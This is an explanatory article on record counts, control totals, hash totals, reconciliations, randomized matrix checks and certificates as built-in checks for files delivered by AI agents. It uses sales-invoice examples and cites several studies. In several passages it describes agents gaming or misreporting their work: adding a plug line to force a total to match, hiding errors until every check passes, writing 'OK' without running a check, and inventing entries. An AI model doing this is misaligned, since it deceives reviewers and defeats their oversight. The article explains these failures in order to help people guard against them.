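# Control Totals, Reconciliations and Other Built-in Checks in Work Delivered by AI Agents

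## What a built-in check is

A built-in check is a test included in a finished piece of work, together with its result, so that someone who did not do the work can see whether a relation that should hold does. A familiar example is the line under a balance sheet that subtracts liabilities and equity from assets and comes to zero. Bookkeepers, auditors and programmers relied on such tests long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses tools such as a spreadsheet or a code interpreter to carry out a task of many steps. The deliverable is the file or set of files the agent hands over at the end, and the reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept it.

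### Hours of work, minutes of review

Agents work much faster than people, but checking their work has not sped up to match. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares workflows across occupations, reports that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks both completed, and that people may still have to verify the results.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured how long that verification takes in *GDPval*, a set of tasks that OpenAI drew from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt at it. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, was about 90 times faster than the expert, taking about four and a half minutes. But graders preferred its version only 39% of the time, and for the other 61% the calculation includes the time for the expert to redo the task. The expected time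 is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. Letting the model try repeatedly before the expert steps in raises that factor to 1.39.

A better model shrinks the last term of that sum but does not shorten the 109-minute review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, used the same figures to show that even a model whose every output was acceptable could not make the expert more than 3.6 times faster, since 404 / (109 + 4.5) ≈ 3.6. If the review took ten minutes, the limit would be about 28 times. A reviewer who repeats the whole 404-minute task saves no time.

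The other way to save time is to skip the review. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One reads it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it, leaving both wrong figures for someone else to find later.

How often such figures occur depends on the work, but the evidence does not justify trusting that work unchecked. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) consider users who may lack the time or expertise to review what they delegate. They gave 19 models chains of 20 edits on documents from 52 professional fields and paired every edit with its reverse, so that a faultless model would end with the original document. One accounting job split a non-profit's ledger by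 expense category and then merged it again. By the end of the chains, the three strongest models, all from early 2026, had corrupted a quarter of the content on average, through errors that were few, severe and silent. Newer models still err on long jobs. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build 101 financial workbooks from scratch, the largest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the best agent got every answer right in only 59% of cases.

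A reviewer also cannot read everything. *Intro to financial modelling part 12*, an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that a big model might hold 3,000 unique formulas. If a modeller gets 95% of them right at the first attempt, 150 are wrong. The article recommends automated checks instead of having a manager spend hours reading.

Lijo's model of checking gives a more exact reason to want built-in checks. Suppose an error takes κ minutes on average to find and R minutes to repair, and one that slips through wastes c minutes later. A worker who knows how often drafts are wrong and minimizes total expected time will let errors through at a rate of κ / (c − R), provided that drafts are wrong more often than that. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. If a check in the file cuts the average search to one minute,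 the rate falls to 1/590, or 0.17%. This gain applies only to errors that the check can expose.

### The parts of a check

Consider an agent that merges the invoice files of three sales regions into one quarterly workbook.

| Region | Invoices | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | $1,000,000 |
| South | 500 | $1,500,000 |
| West | 300 | $900,000 |
| Together | 1,200 | $3,400,000 |

An invariant is a relation that must hold if the work is right. Here the workbook must contain 400 + 500 + 300 = 1,200 invoices, and their amounts must add up to $3,400,000. Some invariants hold by definition. For example, opening cash plus the change in cash equals closing cash. Others follow from the instructions and change with them. If the sales manager tells the agent to leave out cancelled invoices, and 15 are cancelled, a workbook of 1,200 rows is wrong. The invariant then becomes rows received = rows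 kept + rows removed, or 1,200 = 1,185 + 15.

A built-in check tests an invariant and carries the result in the deliverable. It sets the deliverable's own figure against a reference figure, for instance the sum of the amounts in the three files before the merge. The difference is the deliverable's figure minus the reference figure, and the check passes when the difference, taken without its sign, is no larger than the tolerance:

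|deliverable's figure − reference figure| ≤ tolerance

If the merged sheet adds up to $3,400,000, the difference is zero. If it adds up to $3,340,000, the difference is −$60,000, and the minus sign shows that the workbook falls short.

The tolerance for a count of invoices should be zero. Sums of money need a small tolerance because spreadsheets store most decimal fractions only approximately. ICAEW's article gives the example =(0.5-0.4-0.1), which Excel evaluates to a tiny negative number instead of zero. A tolerance of one cent is enough for that. Figures rounded for display need a larger one. Three regional figures rounded to the nearest thousand dollars can each be off by up to $500, so their sum can differ from the exact total by up to $1,500 through rounding alone. But a large tolerance can hide real errors. The average invoice in the example is about $2,833, so a tolerance of $5,000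 would let the check pass with one such invoice missing. When grading numerical answers, Poeltl and colleagues allowed a deviation of one part in a million, which is $3.40 on this total.

ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) uses "check" more broadly, for any visible indicator of an unexpected input or result. That includes warnings about the business, such as a breach of loan terms in a model whose arithmetic is sound. A built-in check in the narrower sense concerns only whether the work is correct. The code's central recommendation, which fits both senses, is that modellers should include an equality test wherever a model separately calculates two values that should match.

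### What does not count as one

A full recalculation repeats the work and compares every figure, so it can find errors that a single sum would miss. It also takes the effort that delegation was supposed to save. A built-in check compares a few figures that the agent has already placed side by side.

A citation shows where a number came from, but the reviewer still has to open the source, find the number and compare the two. Poeltl and colleagues separate sources from check rows in their grading rubric, placing sources under assumptions and check rows under error checks. A workbook fails the check-row criterion if the reader has to add up totals or trace formulas by hand because no row shows whether they agree.

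An agent's statement that it has checked its work contains no comparison. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files thoroughly before submitting them and to end its message with its confidence, from 0 to 100, that they were correct. The instruction to inspect led graders to prefer the results 5 percentage points more often. The confidence number gives a reviewer nothing to verify, and it may well change how hard the reviewer looks. Lijo tested a related effect with an AI model as the reviewer. When he told it that drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but unfounded reassurance could plausibly make their reviews shorter and worse too.

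### Eight kinds of error

Suppose that the agent does everything right in the three-region merge except for one thing. The possible errors fall into eight kinds.

Omission is the loss of something that belongs in the deliverable. The import stops before the last 20 West invoices, worth $60,000, leaving the workbook with 1,180 invoices totalling $3,340,000. In one workbook that Poeltl and colleagues examined, an agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, omitting the final one.

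Duplication is counting the same thing twice. If the agent loads 25 South invoices worth $75,000 a second time, the workbook shows 1,225 invoices and $3,475,000. A formula can also double-count without any extra record. If the grand total includes both the three regional subtotals and the invoices that make them up, it comes to $6,800,000.

An altered value is a changed figure in a record that is still present. If a North invoice for $2,500 becomes $5,200, the total rises to $3,402,700. Laban and colleagues illustrate how little can change on the page with a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800.

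A right value in the wrong place is a correct figure under the wrong label, period or heading. For example, if twenty South invoices worth $50,000 in total are labeled "North", North shows 420 invoices and $1,050,000, and South shows 480 invoices and $1,450,000. This category also includes entries on the wrong side of an account, as when one agent in the study by Poeltl and colleagues booked a payroll-tax payment as money coming in.

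A wrong unit or scale makes every figure in a set wrong by the same factor. If the West office records its amounts in thousands and the agent copies them as dollars, West contributes $900 instead of $900,000, and the total drops to $2,500,900. A formula can also give a wrong result when it combines two correct columns whose units don't match, as in ICAEW's example of a price per tonne multiplied by a quantity in thousands of tonnes.

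A wrong or outdated source is a file that the agent copies accurately but should not have used. Say the South office sent a provisional file on the last day of the quarter and a final one a week later. The provisional file has the same 500 invoices, some of them at estimated prices, and adds up to $1,460,000. If the agent uses that file, the workbook shows $3,360,000. ICAEW describes a similar error in forecasting models, where forecast numbers are accidentally left in after the actual figures arrive.

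An agent can calculate carefully and still be wrong because it misread the instructions or chose a method that an expert would not have used. Suppose a manager wants quarterly sales by delivery date and the agent assigns them by invoice date. All 1,200 invoices may be there with the correct amounts, but the quarterly figure is not the one the manager needs. Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% of the attempts with wrong final answers to misread instructions, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month, and another 28% to a lack of professional judgment, such as comparing two profit figures that do not cover the same income. For the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, the two causes together made up 85%. The tasks required building financial models from scratch. Merging files leaves less to interpret, so the proportion there is probably lower. Still, as agents get better at construction,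 these errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

An invented entry is a record that has no source. For example, the workbook contains a 1,201st invoice, for $3,000, that appears in none of the three files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that all the models they compared sometimes made up data. ICAEW warns that invented entries can also be left in by accident, when a modeller adds dummy numbers to test a formula and forgets to remove them. A plug is an invented entry made only to bring a difference to zero. For example, the agent that lost $60,000 of West invoices adds a $60,000 line called "adjustment", which brings the total back to $3,400,000.

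### The families of checks

A record count compares the number of rows or documents before and after a processing step. A control total does the same with the sum of a meaningful field, such as invoice amounts. A hash total uses the sum of a field that is otherwise meaningless to add up, such as customer numbers. The reference entry *batch control* describes the routine that all three come from, in which data-processing systems test each batch of input records for completeness.

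A check digit is an extra digit that a fixed rule derives from the other digits of an identifier, such as an account number. A checksum is a short value computed from data so that most accidental changes to the data also change the value. A file hash is a longer value of the same kind, computed from a whole file.

A balancing check tests whether two sides that must be equal, such as debits and credits, are equal. A reconciliation compares two separately kept records of the same thing, such as a cash book and a bank statement, and accounts for the difference between them item by item.

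Unit, dimension and scale checks test whether the quantities in a formula are compatible, such as dollars with dollars and thousands with thousands. A cross-estimate roughly recalculates a result from different inputs, such as quarterly sales from the number of customers and their usual spending. Bounds and reasonableness tests compare a figure with its plausible range, and would flag a market share above 100%.

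## What a passing check proves

A passing check proves only that the deliverable's figure and the reference figure agree within the tolerance. The work can still contain errors that leave that agreement intact. For checks that compare sums, simple algebra identifies exactly which errors those are.

### Errors that leave every total unchanged

Suppose that the merged workbook also breaks the quarter's sales down by month. The correct figures, in thousands of dollars, are these:

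| Region | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 340 | 360 | 1,000 |
| South | 450 | 500 | 550 | 1,500 |
| West | 280 | 300 | 320 | 900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 1,140 | 1,230 | 3,400 |

The workbook has to match six totals, none of which the agent calculated. The region totals come from the three sales offices, and the month totals come from head office's billing system.

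Write the nine monthly figures as a list x, running from North in January to West in March. Each check adds up some of the nine, which is the same as multiplying every figure by 1 or 0 and summing. The multipliers for North's total are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and those for January's total are (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Stacking the six rows of multipliers gives a grid H. If b is the list of the six known totals, a correct workbook satisfies

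Hx = b

Now let e be the agent's error, a list of the nine amounts by which its figures are too high or too low. The workbook contains x + e, and its totals are H(x + e) = Hx + He = b + He. The six differences are therefore He, and every check passes exactly when

He = 0

The size of the error does not matter in this condition. An error of any size passes if it cancels in every total.

A single wrong figure can never cancel. If the agent enters West's March sales as 230 instead of 320, the West and March totals both fall short by 90, which also shows the reviewer which cell to open. Errors in two or three figures fail as well, because every affected row and every affected column needs at least two errors that offset each other. The smallest error that passes has four, at the corners of a rectangle:

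| Region | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +d | −d | 0 |
| South | −d | +d | 0 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With d = 20, North shows 320 for both January and February, and South shows 430 for January and 520 for February. All six totals still match. An agent can produce this result with two ordinary mistakes, by labeling $20,000 of South's January invoices as North's and $20,000 of North's February invoices as South's. Either mistake alone would have put both regional totals off by $20,000.

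Only five of the six checks are independent. The region totals and the month totals both add up to 3,400, so any five of them determine the sixth. Five independent checks on nine figures leave a four-dimensional space of undetectable errors. Someone could choose any errors for North and South in January and February, then adjust the other five cells so that every total still matched. *Markov Bases for Two-way Subtable Sum Problems* (Hara, Takemura and Yoshida, 2007) uses the standard result that a series of rectangular changes leads from any table of whole numbers to any other with the same row and column totals, so rectangles account for all of these errors.

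In a table with R rows and C columns, row and column totals leave (R − 1)(C − 1) dimensions unchecked, which is 209 out of 240 for 20 regions and 12 months. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, point out that in a square table the number of totals grows with the side and the number of entries with the area. Catching every possible error would take as many independent checks as entries, which amounts to checking each entry.

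One more independent total removes one dimension. If the South office also confirms its February figure of 500, the rectangle above fails, but the same pattern across North and West in January and March still passes. When the added total is a sum of cells rather than a single figure, the changes that still pass can be more complicated. Hara and colleagues describe a three-by-three table with fixed row totals, fixed column totals and a fixed sum for two diagonally adjacent cells. Changing the first row by +1, +1 and −2 and the second by −1, −1 and +2 leaves all those sums unchanged.

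Four dimensions out of nine does not mean that four-ninths of real errors get through. Unrelated slips would have to cancel exactly in five separate sums, and they rarely do. The risk comes from mistakes that create matching amounts by their nature, such as money moved between headings, exchanged columns or a plug. Ji and colleagues give an example from computer memory, where a fault swaps the two columns of a small table:

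| | Correct | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Second row | 7, 6 | 6, 7 |

The rows still add up to 11 and 13, and the columns still add up to 12 each. The fault has produced a rectangle with d = 1.

### A reference figure with the same error

The condition He = 0 applies only if the reference figures in b are right. If they contain an error f, the check compares b + He with b + f and passes whenever He = f.

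A check that compares a figure with itself always passes. Suppose a workbook's grand total is the sum of its invoice column, and a cell marked "check" subtracts the sum of the same column from that total. If the import lost $60,000 of West invoices, the cell still shows $3,340,000 − $3,340,000 = 0. It would show zero for any set of invoices, including an empty one, so it can't detect errors in them. Rerunning a calculation with the same program is nearly as weak a check. It may expose a temporary hardware fault, but a mistake in the program will produce the same wrong answer both times.

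An error shared by both sides of a check is often harder to spot. An agent may count the rows after the import has cut the file short, then compare the finished workbook with that count. Or it may take both the sales figures and their control total from South's provisional file, which leaves both sides of the comparison $40,000 too low. This second check would fail if the agent lost an invoice after reading the file, but it can't show that the agent read the right file.

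### What a tolerance lets through

A check with a tolerance above zero misses errors that nearly cancel as well as those that cancel exactly, but it raises fewer false alarms, which are failures on correct work.

In the earlier example, three regional figures are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, and a check compares their sum with the exact total. The next table shows how often this check fails on a correct workbook and how often it passes on one missing a $1,200 invoice, assuming every rounding error between −$500 and $500 is equally likely.

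| Tolerance | Correct workbook fails | Workbook without the invoice passes |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 33.3% | 8.5% |
| $1,000 | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| $1,500 | 0% | 71.6% |

Changing the tolerance can only reduce false alarms at the expense of missing more errors, or the reverse, whereas removing the rounding reduces both. If the check compares the unrounded amounts and allows a difference of up to one cent, the correct workbook passes and the missing invoice always causes a failure. Some differences are unavoidable, such as when two offices convert currencies at slightly different rates, and then the right tolerance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed error may do far more harm than a false alarm, which takes the reviewer a few minutes to investigate, but reviewers will soon ignore a check that fails every week for no reason.

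### How much wrong work remains after a pass

Suppose that 20% of an agent's deliverables are wrong, and that a check catches 60% of the wrong ones and never fails on correct work. Out of 1,000 deliverables, 200 are wrong. The check stops 120 of those and passes the other 80, along with all 800 correct ones. The proportion of wrong work among the passes is

80 / (80 + 800) = 9.1%

If a proportion p of deliverables is wrong, and a check catches a proportion c of those and flags no correct ones, the proportion of passing deliverables that are wrong is p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + 1 − p]. When p is 20%, a check would have to catch about 96% of the wrong deliverables to bring that proportion down to 1%.

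The share of passing work that is wrong depends as much on how often the agent makes errors as on how many of them the check catches. On financial workbooks of at least medium difficulty, the best agent that Poeltl and colleagues tested got at least one answer wrong in 41% of cases. If a check caught 60% of those cases, 21.8% of the workbooks that passed would be wrong.

False alarms barely change these numbers, but they take up the reviewer's time. If the check also fails on 5% of correct deliverables, the share of passes that are wrong rises from 9.1% to 9.5%, and one in four of the failures the reviewer investigates turns out to be correct work.

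A second check might also catch 60% of wrong deliverables. If its misses are independent of the first check's, it catches 48 of the remaining 80, and 32 of the 832 deliverables that pass both (3.8%) are wrong. If it catches only the same 120 as the first, the figure stays at 9.1%. With five such checks, the figure would be about 0.3% if their misses were independent and still 9.1% if they all caught the same 120.

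A second check may catch nothing that the first one missed. Suppose that 120 of the 200 wrong deliverables have lost invoices and the other 80 assign sales to the wrong quarter because the agent misread the instructions. A control total on the amounts taken from the source files catches all 120 and none of the 80, and so does a control total on the quantities sold. Comparing the quarter's sales with the warehouse's delivery records would add much more, since it could expose the wrong choice of date. Multiplying the miss rates of several checks is therefore unsafe without grounds for thinking that they fail for different reasons. Experiments on shared mistakes cast doubt on this when one agent wrote all the checks.

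### Why checking can cost less than doing

For some tasks, a strong check takes far less time than the work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on programs that supply evidence for their own results, starts with a schoolroom example of checking that a − b = c by adding b to c and seeing whether the result is a. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) give the equivalent for division in *Certifying Algorithms*. Division is harder to carry out than the multiplication that confirms it.

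In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a more striking case for multiplying matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). Suppose matrix A lists how many of each part go into each product, and matrix B lists what each supplier charges for each part. Multiplying them gives C = AB, the cost of every product from every supplier. With n products, n parts and n suppliers, C has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, so the ordinary method takes about n³ steps. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), the best known method needs on the order of n to the power 2.37.

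Freivalds' test takes on the order of n² steps per round. One round works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each supplier and keep the suppliers that come up heads. As a list r of ones and zeros, this is the random selection.
2. In the finished matrix C, add up each product's costs over the selected suppliers. This gives Cr.
3. Go back to the inputs. Add up each part's prices over the selected suppliers, which gives Br, and multiply the quantities in A by those sums, which gives A(Br).
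4. Compare the two lists. If C is correct they are equal, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

The chance of missing an error is at most 1/2 in each round. If C is wrong, at least one of its entries is off by a nonzero amount z. Once the coin tosses for all the other suppliers are fixed, including that entry's supplier changes the total error in its row by z. The total cannot be zero both with and without that supplier, so at least one of the two results of the last toss exposes the error. With fresh coin tosses in every round, the chance that an error survives k rounds is at most 1/2^k.

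For n = 1,000, ordinary multiplication takes about a billion steps, and one round of the test takes about three million. Twenty rounds take 60 million steps, and a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all of them.

The test catches errors that ordinary totals miss because its sums are control totals over random selections of columns. In the swapped table above, selecting both columns gives the usual row totals of 11 and 13, and selecting neither gives zeros, so both selections match the correct figures. But selecting only the first column gives 6 and 6 instead of 5 and 7, and selecting only the second also gives a mismatch. Two of the four possible selections therefore expose the swap, and no fixed error can cancel out in every selection.

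The same idea works on the sales table if the reviewer can obtain the correct sum for any selection of cells. The reviewer tosses a coin for each of the nine cells to decide whether to select it, then compares the sum of the selected cells with the same sum from the source files. The rectangle of errors cancels in 6 of the 16 possible selections of its four corners, so one round catches it with a probability of 62.5%. The reviewer has to make the selection after the agent has finished, because the proof applies only to errors fixed before the coin tosses. An agent that knew the selection in advance could fit its figures to it.

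Replacing the ones and zeros with numbers from a wider range makes a miss even less likely. Ji and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and prove that the chance of missing an error is then zero in exact arithmetic. Computers round, however, so the comparison needs a tolerance ε. The chance of a miss is then at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ grows in proportion to the error. That chance is at most 0.08% if the tolerance is one-thousandth of σ, and at most 8% if it is one-tenth of σ.

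Some calculations have no such shortcut. *Maverick* (2026), which applies Freivalds' test to the calculations inside language models, notes that the advantage disappears when a matrix multiplies a single column of numbers. Computing and checking that result each take about n² steps.

### Program checkers and certificates

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned such examples into a general theory. Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to compute, and x one particular input. As McConnell and colleagues state the definition, a checker is an efficient randomized procedure, allowed to run P on other inputs as well, that meets two requirements:

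- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer on x with high probability.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

Under the definition, the checker may accept or reject if P is right on x but wrong on some other input. Acceptance is therefore evidence about this one answer, not about the program in general. That suits a reviewer, who has to decide about one deliverable and doesn't need to know whether the agent is always reliable.

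The approach is most useful when the work is complicated and the check is simple. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* uses the example of Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which takes fewer steps than the ordinary method but needs more intricate code, so programmers have more chances to make mistakes. The check does not depend on how the program reached its answer.

Some results are hard to check on their own but easy to check with a little extra output, called a certificate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses sorting as an example. A sorted list has to be in order and contain exactly the items of the original. Checking the order takes one pass, but without a certificate, checking that the items are the same is about as hard as sorting them again.

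Suppose an agent has to sort three invoices for $300, $100 and $200, and delivers $100, $150 and $350. The list is in order, the record count is still three and the control total is still $600. All three checks pass, but two of the amounts are wrong. If the agent must also put each invoice's original row number beside it, the correct result is $100 from row 2, $200 from row 3 and $300 from row 1. A short formula can confirm that each row number appears exactly once and that each amount matches the source. A list that passes this test and is in order must be correct. The row numbers serve as the certificate, and for the 1,200 invoices in the merged workbook they add one column.

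McConnell and colleagues say that the checking procedure should be simple and that the user should also be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer. The second requirement matters to a reviewer who isn't a programmer, because without that understanding they also have to take it on trust that a passing check implies a correct result.

### Why the guarantees need an exact specification

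These guarantees hold for tasks whose correct result someone has defined exactly. McConnell and colleagues specify a task with a precondition, which defines the legitimate inputs, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. For the matrix product, the inputs must be two matrices A and B of matching size, and the output must equal AB. The probability given by Freivalds' test refers to whether the output satisfies that equation.

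A proof that looks complete can fail because a precondition isn't met. Suppose an agent searches a list for invoice 1057 by repeatedly halving it, and reports that the number is missing because 1056 and 1058 are next to each other. This proves the invoice is missing if the list is in ascending order, but otherwise it may be elsewhere in the list.

The request "Prepare the quarterly sales" doesn't define an exact correct result until someone decides which date assigns a sale to a quarter, whether cancelled invoices count and which exchange rate applies. The agent may make these choices itself and write checks that test the result perfectly against them. If it assigns sales by invoice date when the manager wanted delivery date, a checker for "the sum of all invoices dated in this quarter" will correctly accept the result. No amount of random testing will reveal the mistake, because the deliverable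 satisfies a specification that is itself wrong.

Much of an agent's work contains steps with an exact specification, such as merging files, sorting rows, converting currencies at a stated rate and multiplying prices by quantities. A well-designed check can come close to proving that those steps were done correctly. The reviewer's attention is then more useful on the choices that turned the request into a specification.

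### From "all checks pass" to "accept"

A reviewer who accepts a deliverable because every check passes is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The checks ran on the file that the reviewer received.
2. They would have failed if the file had contained a serious error.
3. Their reference figures are independent of whatever could have gone wrong in the work.
4. The errors that they cannot detect are unimportant.

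An "OK" in a cell of the delivered file doesn't prove that the file passed the check, because the agent wrote that cell too. The agent may have run the comparison on data in memory and then lost rows while saving, changed a formula after the last test, or typed the result without running anything. For this reason, *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* calls for the procedure that validates a certificate to be independent of the program that produced it. In a workbook with live formulas, the reviewer can test the check by adding $1,000 to one invoice in a copy and seeing whether the difference changes by $1,000. If it does, the check works and depends on that invoice, but it may not cover the others.

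The rectangle shows that matching totals don't rule out serious errors, since d can be any size. Even the weaker claim that the checks catch most serious errors requires a catch rate, which reviewers rarely have. They could estimate one by planting known errors in a copy and counting how many the checks catch, but people plant only the errors they have thought of. If they deleted fifty invoices, a control total could catch every deletion, but the test wouldn't show whether it catches errors caused by misread instructions.

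**Independent references.** Even a figure from an outside source is a weaker check if the agent can see it and adjust the work to match. In the example of 1,000 deliverables, 200 contain errors, and 120 of those fail the check at first. If the agent keeps working until every check passes and properly repairs all 120, 80 deliverables (8%) are still wrong. If it hides the 120 errors behind plugs instead, 200 (20%) are still wrong, as many as without any check. The reviewer sees 1,000 passes in both cases. One remedy is for the reviewer to withhold a reference figure, such as the total from the billing system, and compare the work against it after delivery.

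**Unimportant remainders.** Whether an undetected error matters depends on what people will use the deliverable for, so no check result can settle it. The $20,000 rectangle does no harm to a manager who needs only the company's sales for the quarter, but it matters if the company pays regional bonuses on monthly sales.

A rough calculation can help decide whether to look further. Suppose a wrong deliverable wastes 600 minutes if it slips through, the figure from Lijo's example. After one check, with 9.1% of passing work still wrong, the expected loss is about 55 minutes per deliverable. Leaving repair time aside, spending half an hour reviewing the instructions and the method is worthwhile if it finds more than 55% of the remaining errors. After two independent checks, the expected loss is about 23 minutes, so the same review would take longer than the time it could save. For a tax filing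 in which a mistake does a hundred times as much damage, the review would be worthwhile even if it found only 2% of the remaining errors.

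## Record counts, control totals and hash totals

The simplest way to protect a reference figure from an agent's mistakes is to calculate it before the agent starts. If the three sales offices count their invoices and add up the amounts before they send the files, no later import, merge or filter can change those figures. Data-processing departments based a routine called batch control on this idea when each sale was recorded on a punched card.

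### Batch control on punched cards

IBM's *Document and Accounting Controls* (1961) describes the routine for installations that ran on cards and magnetic tape. A clerk gathered documents into a batch and filled in a batch control ticket with the batch number, the number of documents, and the first and last serial numbers. The receiving department signed a copy of the ticket and sent it back without delay, so both departments could account for every document. From there, control worked in four steps:

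1. As the batch entered the installation, staff counted the documents or added up a field such as the amount.
2. The figures traveled with the batch, for example on the last card of the deck or in a label at the end of a tape.
3. The machine recomputed the figures during each operation and compared them with the originals. When it sorted a tape, it did so on every pass.
4. If the figures differed, staff found the cause and corrected it.

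IBM points out that a machine could often do this balancing during its normal run without taking extra time. An agent's script can likewise count rows and add up a column while it reads the data.

Repeating the comparison after each step also shows where an error arose. The accounts department in IBM's example kept a control sheet with a total for each day's entries. If the customers' balances didn't match the control sheet at the end of the month, staff sorted the transactions by entry date and compared the daily totals. They then had to check individual entries only for the day whose totals didn't match.

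Auditors still looked for these controls forty years later. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Select Application Controls Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons's Sentry Database* (2003) reprints federal audit guidance that an out-of-balance batch should not be processed further until someone has resolved the difference. According to the guidance, the mistake may be in the control figure. If a clerk miscounts 400 invoices as 399, the totals will disagree even though the data is correct, and an agent that changes the data to match the count will introduce an error.

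### What each figure adds

In a textbook chapter on batch processing, Open Textbooks for Hong Kong calls a record count the minimum needed to control completeness. It catches lost and repeated records if it counts the right kind of item. If an invoice has three lines and the import drops one of them, the number of invoices stays the same, and only a count of lines reveals the loss. A record count also can't detect that an amount has changed or that one invoice has replaced another.

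A control total on the amounts catches a changed amount, such as the North invoice for $2,500 that became $5,200. The record count is still useful because it can catch errors that the total misses. If an import loses both a $2,500 invoice and the credit note that cancelled it, recorded as −$2,500, the total stays the same but the count falls by two.

A hash total can reveal that a record has the wrong identifier even when its amount is right. If an agent records an invoice under customer 4471 instead of 4417, the record count and dollar total still match, but the sum of customer numbers is 54 too high. For companies that bill only some of their customers at a time, IBM suggests a hash total of account numbers to confirm that the run included every account due for billing. ACT Wiki's *Hash total* notes that such totals detect many errors but not all. Codes that contain letters can't be added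 up, and Excel keeps only 15 significant digits of a number, so a longer account number can change during import.

All three figures suit steps that should leave the data unchanged, such as copying, sorting and merging. A calculation produces new values, so a total taken beforehand may no longer match. But if the calculation multiplies every amount by the same number, the new total must equal the old total times that number, apart from rounding. For example, at 0.92 euros to the dollar, amounts that total $3,400,000 must total €3,128,000 after conversion.

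IBM gives a method called the proof factor for checking products with different multipliers. To check 4 × 7 and 8 × 9, for example, the user chooses a proof factor larger than either multiplier, say 10. The machine multiplies 7 by 4 and by the remaining 6 (10 − 4), then 9 by 8 and by the remaining 2 (10 − 8). The four results, 28, 42, 72 and 18, must add up to 10 × (7 + 9), or 160. This catches arithmetic errors, which a modern spreadsheet seldom makes, but misses a wrong multiplier. If the agent looks up a price of 5 instead of 4, both results for that line become 35, and the sum is still 160.

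### A join that repeats rows

Wrong row counts often come from a join, which combines two tables by matching a column they share. Suppose the sales manager wants each customer's industry beside each invoice, so the agent joins the 1,200 invoices to a customer table by customer number. One South customer has twelve invoices of $2,500 each and appears in the customer table twice, with an old address and a new one. Each of those invoices matches both rows, so the result has 1,212 rows and adds up to $3,430,000.

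The count is 12 too high and the total is $30,000 too high. The extra rows therefore average $2,500 each, which already suggests which invoices are involved.

Suppose the agent then filters out customers with no industry listed, which drops twelve other invoices. The count returns to 1,200 and passes. Whether the dollar total passes depends on what the dropped invoices were worth.

To see what a hash total adds, suppose the invoice numbers run from 1001 to 1400 in North, 2001 to 2500 in South and 3001 to 3300 in West. Their sum, the hash total, is 2,550,600. The join repeats invoices 2101 to 2112. The table gives the resulting difference for each check.

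| After the join | Count | Amount | Sum of invoice numbers | South amount | West amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +12 | +$30,000 | +25,278 | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Filter drops 3101–3112, worth $36,000 | 0 | −$6,000 | −12,000 | +$30,000 | −$36,000 |
| Filter drops 3101–3112, worth $30,000 | 0 | 0 | −12,000 | +$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Filter drops 2201–2212, worth $30,000 | 0 | 0 | −1,200 | 0 | 0 |

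Totals by region catch the third case, which the overall count and amount miss. In the last case, the repeated and dropped invoices both belong to South, so the regional totals also match and only the sum of invoice numbers reveals the error. A repeated invoice can easily match a dropped one in amount, because companies that sell subscriptions or charge standard fees issue many invoices for the same sum.

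A count after each step would have caught all four cases. The agent would have recorded 1,200 rows after the import, 1,212 after the join and 1,200 after the filter. The count of 1,212 is wrong regardless of what the filter does. If the agent compared only the first and last counts, the two errors could cancel and go unnoticed.

Before joining anything, the agent could also check that each customer number appears only once in the customer table. If it does, the join cannot repeat an invoice.

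### Comparing the full sets of invoice numbers

Errors can also cancel out in a hash total. Suppose the workbook repeats invoices 2103 and 2104 and lacks 2102 and 2105. Both pairs of invoice numbers add up to 4,207. If all four are South invoices for $2,500, the count, the dollar total, the regional totals and the hash total all match. The algebra of unseen errors implies that adding more totals would catch more of these errors, but not all of them.

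Comparing the full sets of invoice numbers closes it for missing, extra and repeated records. The agent lists every number in the source files and every number in the workbook, then reports three results:

- numbers in the source that are missing from the workbook (2102 and 2105);
- numbers in the workbook that are not in the source (none);
- numbers that appear more than once in the workbook (2103 and 2104).

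Federal guidance reprinted by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General applies the same comparison to payroll. A time sheet without a matching pay record may belong to someone who isn't an employee. A pay record without a time sheet may mean an employee won't be paid on time, and two time sheets for one pay record suggest a duplicate.

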